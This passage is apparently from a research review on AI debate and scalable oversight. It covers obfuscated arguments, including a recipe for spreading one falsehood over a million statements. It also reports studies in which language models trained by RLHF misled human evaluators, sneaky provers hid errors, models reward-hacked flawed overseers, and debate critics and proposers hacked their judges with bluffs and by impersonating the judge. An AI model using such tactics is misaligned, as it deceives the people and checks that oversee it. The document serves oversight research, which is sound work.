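Kovařík and Carey prove that the correct answer wins if each side has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact, so more time solves this problem. To detect debates that are too short, they suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak. If this changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably unreliable. The test can miss failures, though. Suppose an answer is correct only if every fact on a long list is true. If the honest debater runs out of turns before reaching the end of the list, the dishonest debater can win in either order by talking about something else.

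A debater whose opponent is stalling knows how to reply but doesn't have enough time. Barnes and Christiano worried most about arguments that the honest debater couldn't answer no matter how much time she had.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, in which a few flawed steps support a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong. The honest debater can say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

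But a dishonest debater can claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere and that he doesn't know where. Some honest arguments are also very long and depend on so many steps that a few mistakes would ruin them. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very probably free of mistakes, and one who says it very probably isn't.

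Checking a few steps barely helps the judge tell an honest argument from a dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely, and that a dishonest argument has one flawed step in a million while an honest one has none. If she checks 1,000 steps at random and finds them all correct, her confidence that the argument is honest rises from 50% to about 50.03%.

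The rules that worked against other tactics don't help here either. Cross-examination catches a debater who needs to change his story, but here the dishonest debater can commit to every detail in advance, since his opponent doesn't know which one to attack. The payments can even work against the honest debater. She pays to choose which step the debate examines next, but she has to guess, and she usually picks a step that is correct. The same thing happens to a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument.

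The obfuscated argument problem also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that her opponent should be able to find a flaw in her argument if there were one. If she could, his failure to find one would count in her favour. She may be unable to because the claim isn't true, because she doesn't know whether it is true, or because she knows it only from an intuition she can't explain to the judge.

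### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing those two primes, which are extremely hard to find. The debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater reports the result of the test and gives a two-step proof that the test works. The first step is that a certain lemma is true, and the second is that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater also argues in two steps, claiming that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. He picks X so that the two steps seem about equally doubtful.

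The honest debater knows that at least one of her opponent's steps is false, but she can't tell which. If she could reliably tell which half of a range contains a factor, she could halve the range each time and find a factor after about a thousand questions. Her opponent can also say that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, although he doesn't know which. If the debate continues, it reaches some small claim that one side calls certain and the other calls almost certain.

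Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that the proof is sound, while her failure to find a factor would be no evidence for his argument. The debate could also ban arguments like his. When a reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, nobody replied, but on AXRP Barnes agreed that this proof would not be very long. The example would be more worrying if the honest argument were also long. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

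### Spreading one falsehood over a million statements

A second example, from formal logic, shows how somebody can make a flaw as hard to locate as they like. In logic, "if P then Q" counts as false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose that a debater has to defend a false claim, F. He picks a proposition A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts two things:

- A
- if A then F

Together the two claims imply F, which is false, so at least one of them must be false. The first is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one is therefore false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true.

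He can now defend each of these statements in a similar way. To defend any statement S, he picks a new proposition P that is also about 50% likely, and asserts "if P then S" and "if (if P then S) then S". These two imply S. If S is true, both of them are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if P is true, and the second if P is false. Using B for the first statement and C for the second, and writing "→" for "if … then", he gets four statements:

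| Facts nobody has settled | B → A | (B → A) → A | C → (A → F) | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **false** | true | true | true |
| A false, B false | true | **false** | true | true |
| A true, C true | true | true | **false** | true |
| A true, C false | true | true | true | **false** |

If the propositions are like independent coin tosses, each of the four statements has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further level doubles the number of statements, but still only one is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has about a one in a million chance of picking the false one.

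This takes the dishonest debater very little work. The debate follows a single path from the top to the bottom, so he never writes out the million statements and needs only one new proposition at each level, 20 in all. He doesn't need to know whether any of them is true. In the CDO fraud, the seller had a list of lemons that an auditor might find, but here no such record exists.

How well an obfuscated argument works depends on what the honest debater knows. To reach the false statement, she has to judge 20 propositions correctly, one at each level. If she can only guess, her chance of reaching it is one in a million. If she has a 90% chance of judging each proposition correctly, her overall chance is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. So the dishonest debater needs many propositions whose truth his opponent can't determine.

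The statements at the bottom are also hard to read. Each consists of nested implications about propositions whose truth nobody has established, and a judge who happened to pick the false one might not recognise it. The example shows how a debater can spread doubt thinly across many statements, but the debater would need something else to persuade a person.

### Obfuscated arguments about physics

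For ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano give an informal recipe. The debater starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and assuming it should give his answer real support. He then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, and repeats the procedure for these new claims.

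If the honest debater challenges a subclaim that happens to be true, her dishonest opponent is defending a true statement and will probably win. If she accepts one that happens to be false, he can use it as a premise from then on. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make his answer easy to support.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three: the icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of them without looking at every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake. One reader noticed that in the ball example the honest debater had spread her doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, as someone would who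 knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano also began two honest trees, to see whether a judge could recognise obfuscated arguments by their length and by how much depends on each step. The honest trees were long and fragile too. Each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. Where the argument ended, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident before she would favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Small doubts add up, so if each of 30 steps had an independent 96% chance of being correct, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them were.

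In the honest iceberg tree, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one claim, because nobody had considered what quotations Wikipedia could provide to support it. Fixing this would have meant going back to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air. A correct argument can therefore lose just because its author divided it up awkwardly.

Another possible sign of dishonesty is that the argument isn't the debater's real reason for the belief, but this is often true of honest experts too. They may reach an answer through shortcuts and intuition, then have to build a different argument for someone who lacks them.

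The evidence here is weaker than for the theorems about sorting or SAT. Barnes and Christiano published examples of obfuscated arguments, but no figures for how often they misled judges. On AXRP, Barnes said that the team had produced a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown that the method works, and she did not think other people should necessarily be convinced. When a reader asked whether the team had tested whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Without such a test, we don't know whether the flaws were hard for experts in general to find or only for the people working on the debates.

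The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics, since the only example from another field, RSA-2048, had a suspicious structure. The published material doesn't settle this either. The reply was that people may not be naturally good at the strategy and that machine learning models might be better. If so, experiments with people would understate the danger, and the debates that researchers later ran between trained language models would be a more direct test.

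### Debating whether the argument is suspicious

Even if the honest debater can't find the flaw, she may notice that the argument is an odd way to approach the problem. She could then start a second debate about whether her opponent's argument is obfuscated. When this was suggested in the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, someone replied that it was the natural next step but might fail because of the kind of reasons she would have to give. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. That feeling can be very reliable, but she can't break it down into steps for somebody who hasn't solved the same problems.

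The dishonest debater has an easier task, because his argument only has to look normal to the judge. Barnes said on AXRP that in a debate about mechanics, she might suspect an argument because she knows that explanations based on energy are usually simpler, but in a debate about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Kovařík and Carey had similarly warned, when discussing stalling, that a second debate about whether a debater was arguing fairly might be even harder to judge than the original question.

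### From PSPACE to MA

Because of the obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano concluded that their original hope had been too optimistic, and that debate can essentially be trusted only for conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. In complexity terms, if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, debate reaches MA instead of PSPACE. In MA, which stands for Merlin–Arthur, Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers, with only a small chance of error.

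An argument that splits in two at each of 60 levels has about 10<sup>18</sup> steps at the bottom. The original hope for debate was that the judge could follow one path of 60 steps and trust the rest, because a debater would have steered her towards any flaw. If the debaters can't find the flaw, somebody has to be able to search the whole argument.

An argument can also be safe if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many of its steps are. If it could fail only when at least 1 step in 100 was wrong, checking 500 steps at random would find a flaw more than 99% of the time. The later prover-estimator debate relies on a condition of this sort. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small enough or robust enough. By their account, an expert can justifiably be 90% confident on far more questions than those for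 which she could write an argument of reasonable length that establishes the same confidence for a layperson.

On AXRP, Barnes described how this could happen with a trained model, which may rely on a rule of thumb only because the rule worked throughout training. A debater could in principle claim that the rule did well on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge one half, but neither debater would remember the data in enough detail. Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to imitative generalisation, which tries to put what a model has learned from data into a form that people can examine.

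One reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments, in language the judge understands, before the debate begins. The honest debater could then quote any passage that was contradictory or unsupported. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write out, so it also handles only problems in MA.

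That limit would matter less if every argument an AI system can handle had a reasonably short version for people. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains why some may not. An AI system may be able to judge a computation in a short form, while the form people can judge is too long for the system to produce. Suppose the human version has the cube of the number of steps in the AI system's version. A computation that takes the system a million steps would need 10<sup>18</sup> steps in the human version. Protocols that explore only part of the human version avoid writing it all out, but they can run into obfuscated arguments again.

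### The same problem without an opponent

Iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed, also relies on decomposition but has no debate. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer directly, so the person can use it on still harder questions. Irving and colleagues describe amplification and debate as roughly equivalent in theory. However, in standard amplification a person, or a model trained to imitate one, chooses the subquestions, rather than an adversary.

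Barnes and Christiano nevertheless thought obfuscated arguments could limit amplification too. According to a short explanation in the comments, the equivalent problem is a decomposition that includes questions the system doesn't know how to answer. For example, one could divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into a million ranges and ask whether each contains a prime factor. A system that always answered "no" would be right about all but one or two ranges, but a person who combined the answers would wrongly conclude that the number has no factors.

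A good decomposition can also produce a million plausible-looking answers, and we can't always distinguish it from an obfuscated argument without going through the entire tree. The person who asked about the ranges may not have meant to deceive anybody, and may not have known that the system couldn't answer the one question that mattered.

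## Language models rewarded for human approval

In the physics debates, the dishonest debaters were people assigned to defend wrong answers. Language models don't usually get such instructions. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate some of the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training could make the model better at producing wrong answers that people approve. Since 2024, researchers have looked for this effect and for signs that training makes outputs harder to check.

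### Higher approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

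The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a general reward model, based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They trained another with a task-specific reward model, based on people's ratings of arguments about such passages. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They did this to imitate people, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The automatic reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

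Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
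|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were barely more likely to be correct after training. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase in that row.

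After the task-specific training, the readers did worse than chance. They weren't much better than chance before it, probably because they had only three minutes and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read.

In the reading task, training mostly made the model's arguments more persuasive. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. A more persuasive answer isn't necessarily harder to check, since a reader can find out whether a quotation is invented by searching the passage for it.

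Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Programs that became harder to read

The programming task provides separate evidence about how hard the outputs were to check. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one example, the error in the earlier model's program was in a clearly labelled function, and evaluators found it easily. The trained model's program for the same problem had no helper functions and used nested loops and conditions. Evaluators relied on writing tests instead of following its logic. The program passed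 all their tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

People spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 on the earlier ones. The limit was 600 seconds, so the average couldn't have risen much further. The study didn't measure how long people would have taken to judge the trained model's programs as accurately as the earlier ones, which would have shown directly how much the effort of checking changed.

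Confusing people is also unlikely to be the reason training favoured unreadable code, because the reward came from two automatic tests whose results don't depend on readability. The code probably became less readable as a side effect of something else, such as patching a program until it handled the easy cases.

### How ordinary the training was

Wen and colleagues described their training as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code, reran part of the experiment, and disputed this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026.

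In the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. So the model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check its answer. In the reruns, the trained model picked the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

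Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages. This required a newer model that could read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to over 70% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore can't fully explain the original result, and the choice of model or prompt must have mattered too.

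They reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would still accept more of the wrong answers after the corrected training. In the programming task, they found that their code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code, which would be another explanation for the loss of readability. They didn't test this, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such problems accounted for most of the effect on programming.

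Wen and colleagues replied that they had never prompted the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read it, and they said cutting long inputs is common in practice. Overseers often lack time, but the system they supervise can usually read the material. When neither the overseer nor the system can tell which answer is right, training can only improve how an answer sounds. The reading result is therefore weak evidence about RLHF in cases where the model could have found the right answer.

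### Correct solutions that people could not follow

Outputs can become harder to check even when the reward is accurate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions became longer and often solved the same problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

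People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

This is better evidence than the reading task that training can make outputs harder to check without any instruction to deceive. No judge took part in the training, so the model can't have been rewarded for fooling one with unreadable solutions. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training did little to keep the model's steps clear.

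### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to keep the solutions legible, or clear and easy to check. A large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a model trained with about a thousandth of the computation (the verifier) scores how likely each one is to be correct. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In the helpful role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

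In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score is above the average for the same problem and role. If this difference is V, the rewards are:

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above-average score | V | −V |
| Incorrect, above-average score | −V | V |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

The reward in the last row puts being convincing ahead of being correct or incorrect. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, which worked less well. With that reward, the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could probably tell them apart without learning to check the maths.

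Each round of training begins with a new verifier, which learns from a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions by earlier provers. A new copy of the prover then trains against it. If the sneaky prover finds a trick that fools one verifier, the next verifier is trained on examples of that trick labelled as incorrect, so the sneaky prover has to find another.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over time. An early one, about how many glasses of lemonade were left after a sale, discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one worked out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It set out each step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps followed correctly from that error. In a pilot study, people also judged the sneaky solutions from later rounds less accurately. But only ten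 people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kirchner and colleagues ran a larger study of the helpful solutions, with 75 people and about 16,000 judgments. People judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and the model solved substantially more problems.

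The model gained only about half as much accuracy with this method as when it was rewarded for correct answers alone, according to OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. This may be partly because the model has to use the same text to work out an answer and to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates these tasks by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite the solutions so they are easier to check. This improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the evidence for better legibility was qualitative, and the paper left tests with people for later work.

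### Flaws that the sneaky prover did not find

In legibility training, the verifier learns from the misleading solutions that the sneaky prover happens to find, so it may never learn to reject a kind of flaw that the prover never tries. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the ideal outcome of their game has both soundness and completeness. But the proof assumes a prover that can produce any solution, and real training may stop long before reaching that outcome.

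To look for remaining weaknesses, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three different rewards. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training computation resisted all three attacks after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps tested. Verifiers with a thousandth could still be fooled in several later rounds. The researchers describe these tests as far from complete, and a stronger attacker or a longer search might find other flaws.

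A larger verifier isn't always better, though. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover could simulate the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. If so, the prover had the kind of advantage that Gutfreund and colleagues' finder gets from having a copy of the solver.

The method also needs problems with known answers, so that developers can label an obfuscated argument as incorrect even if nobody can find its flaw. The verifier might then learn to reject similar arguments, provided they look different from honest ones. For questions that nobody can answer independently, developers would have to hope that what the models learned on other problems carries over. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of school maths problems, so they couldn't test whether it does.

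### Paying a model to exploit its overseer

An oversight method may look reliable only because the model never searched for the method's weaknesses. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses this by rewarding a model for exploiting an overseer with known flaws. In a simplified version of the party game Codenames, the model is given six good words and four bad ones and produces a clue. A program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it reaches a bad one, and the score is the number of good words it guessed.

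The overseer, another program, estimates the score, and the model receives that estimate as its reward. The model trained with a flawless overseer scored 3.29 on average. The model trained with a negligent overseer, which ignored two of the four bad words, scored only 2.78, while the overseer's estimate was 4.22. When the model also earned extra reward for the gap between the negligent overseer's judgment and a flawless one's, its true score fell to 1.73 and the estimate was still 4.00. The negligent overseer therefore greatly overestimated the score even without the extra reward.

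Finding such weaknesses took little skill. A simple program that sampled clues at random and kept the one with the highest reward exploited the overseer even more than the trained model did. With the extra reward, it scored 1.12, while the overseer estimated 3.83. Quirks in how the guessing program measured similarity may explain part of this result.

One remedy was to train a second model to criticise the clues. The first model lists the good words it is aiming for, and the critic claims that the program will guess a particular bad word before one of them. The overseer only has to check the critic's claims. The critic protected the negligent overseer almost completely. The model's true score was 2.95 without the extra reward and 2.87 with it.

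Criticism did not correct a biased overseer, who underestimated how similar two of the bad words were to the clue even when comparing them directly. With this overseer, the true scores were 2.60 and 2.40. Pointing out an error that the overseer overlooked only helps if the overseer recognises it as an error. The critic's task was also easier than that of the honest debaters in physics, since a single comparison could expose a bad clue.

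How much damage an overseer's errors do also depends on whether the model can learn where they occur. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this with monitors that penalise a model during training when they detect reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task). The study also simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, leaving 90% or 70% correct. These simulated monitors prevented reward hacking as well as, or better than, real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

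Random errors don't give the model a pattern to exploit. With the monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. A real monitor may repeatedly miss particular kinds of hacking, and training can then push the model towards them. Measuring the monitor's accuracy before training would not reveal this.

### Whether the models planned any of this

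None of these experiments shows a model planning to seek out cases its overseer cannot check. The researchers chose the questions, so the models controlled only their answers. The sneaky prover had instructions to hide a flaw, and the Codenames model earned extra reward for misleading its overseer. Wen and colleagues' models had no such instructions or reward, but training could have produced their behaviour without any plan.

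Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. The model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, or it may have had one that the probe missed.

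A more direct test would let a model choose between methods that solve a problem equally well but differ in how hard the results are to check. Researchers could vary how carefully the model expects somebody to check its work. If it chose the harder-to-check method only when it expected a weak check, a habit of writing complicated answers would not explain its choice.

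## Language models trained to win debates

Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems through debate and rewarding the winner of each debate. An opponent that looks for flaws might keep a model from learning to exploit its judge. But for years, most debate experiments with language models involved no training and only tested whether a judge chose better answers after reading a debate.

The results were mixed. Elasky and Nakasako report that debate showed promise when the judge couldn't see the text the debaters were quoting. Shah and colleagues report that without such an information gap, a weak judge did not do significantly better with a debate than when it answered the question itself.

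*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training couldn't show whether debate leads a model to give better answers of its own. In the summer of 2026, two groups published reinforcement learning experiments that tested this by letting the model choose the answer it would defend.

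### A critic that learned to condemn everything

In the first experiment, published in July, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model, on the harder problems in a well-known collection of competition mathematics. One copy of the model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, commented on it. The judge, a weaker model called Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers called this protocol propose-critique-decide. In the short version, the judge decided after one critique. In the long version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded once more before the judge decided.

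The researchers compared both versions with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, which they called consultancy, the judge alone determined the proposer's reward. The other rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer. They expected consultancy to do worst and training on the true answers to do best.

With the Llama judge, the results followed that order. The proposer became more accurate on new problems in all four cases, and both debate versions finished between consultancy and training on true answers. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, the results of the four cases were hard to tell apart. That judge could already separate correct from incorrect solutions almost perfectly before training, so a critic had little to add.

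In the long version, however, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

Transcripts showed why. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it contained a mistake. The researchers named these attacks "spurious critiques". In the long version, the critic also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

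The researchers blamed two features of the rules. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, and earned nothing for being honest about a correct one. It also spoke last, so it could make claims that nobody had a chance to rebut. The researchers suggested making both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily if the proposer could show that a critique was spurious. The second fix would still need somebody to decide which critiques were spurious, and a judge that falls for them is poorly suited to do so.

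Solutions improved while the judge became less accurate, probably because training compared solutions with one another. For each problem, the researchers ran eight debates and reinforced the proposals that scored above the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, and later accepts only 20% and 5%. If half the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 57.5%. But a correct solution is still more likely to win than an incorrect one, so training continues to favor correct solutions.

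How much the judge's decline matters depends on what the developer uses the judge for. A developer who needs it only during training might accept a harsh judge, but an overseer who also used it to decide which work to accept would have lost completeness, because the judge would reject most honest and correct work.

The July results are tentative. The published curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different. The researchers wrote that they had partly been aiming for a positive result and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They also hadn't tried keeping the critic fixed, which would have shown whether training it contributed anything.

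Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) raise another concern in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model could already solve most of these problems before training, which they think is why the July researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit.

### Debate against a harder baseline

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those in a contest for strong school mathematicians. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model acts as the judge and supplies the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed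 it. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge's reward with the true answers would have gained 4.7 points. Debate gained 2.1 of them, or about 45%.

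Accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. When the model trained with the judge alone, its reward kept rising after the peak while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its highest level for much longer.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge, or of an imaginary critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

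These tricks didn't appear when a real critic was present, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was faulty. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble, for example about whether a question meant real or complex numbers. Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because agreeing with the proposer earned it no votes.

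The comparison has some weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters with a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for writing solutions, so part of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower training. However, when they matched earlier and later versions of the two roles, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of training, so the model was apparently not still developing a new trick. They also ran the training on true answers only once, and they acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the two-point difference is, because repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

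### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won nearly every debate. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but left the critic's private reasoning unlimited. With the 150-word limit, the critic still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

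Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. Both experiments from 2026 produced a critic that exploited its judge. In one, the researchers kept this under control by limiting the critic to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a dishonest critic. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's statements matter only for the reward they produce. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the best available case whatever the truth is, and would count its lies as part of normal operation. But they admit that their critics fell short of this ideal, writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw.

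This setting also put debate at a disadvantage. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and flawed reasoning can still reach a correct answer. Even a judge that accepted the critic's objection might therefore have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues note that debate then saves the judge less work than intended.

### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem on its own. When this judge worked alone, the proposer learned to exploit it very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it further. With both, proposers trained with the weakened judge were nearly as accurate as those trained with the ordinary judge and only a critique. Letting the proposer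 answer the critique made no difference with the ordinary judge.

The debates disappointed the researchers. Facing the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer answered in bold type and capitals, and accused the critic of misconduct. An invented quotation is easy to check, because the judge has the solution in front of it. This was judge hacking, and it gives no sign that the critic chose claims because they were hard to check.

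Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one. The proposer learned to exploit this even faster than the usual method, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, which are easier to read but don't help much if the judge doesn't examine them. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell more quickly, and the researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

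### Whether the critic has to be trained

The DeepMind researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer, because in preliminary runs a critic that never changed did no better than the judge alone. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result with a method that takes less compute. The group imitated training by generating many outputs and selecting the most successful, a technique called best-of-N.

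For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely the proposer was to be right in each debate. The researchers imitated a trained critic by favouring the critiques that lowered this estimate most, as if the critic had picked the best of ten. They imitated a trained proposer by favouring the solutions that kept the estimate highest against those critiques. Because they had kept every sample, they could make either side stronger without changing the other. But each question required about 52,500 outputs and cost about $500, and the main study covered only 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and grid puzzles.

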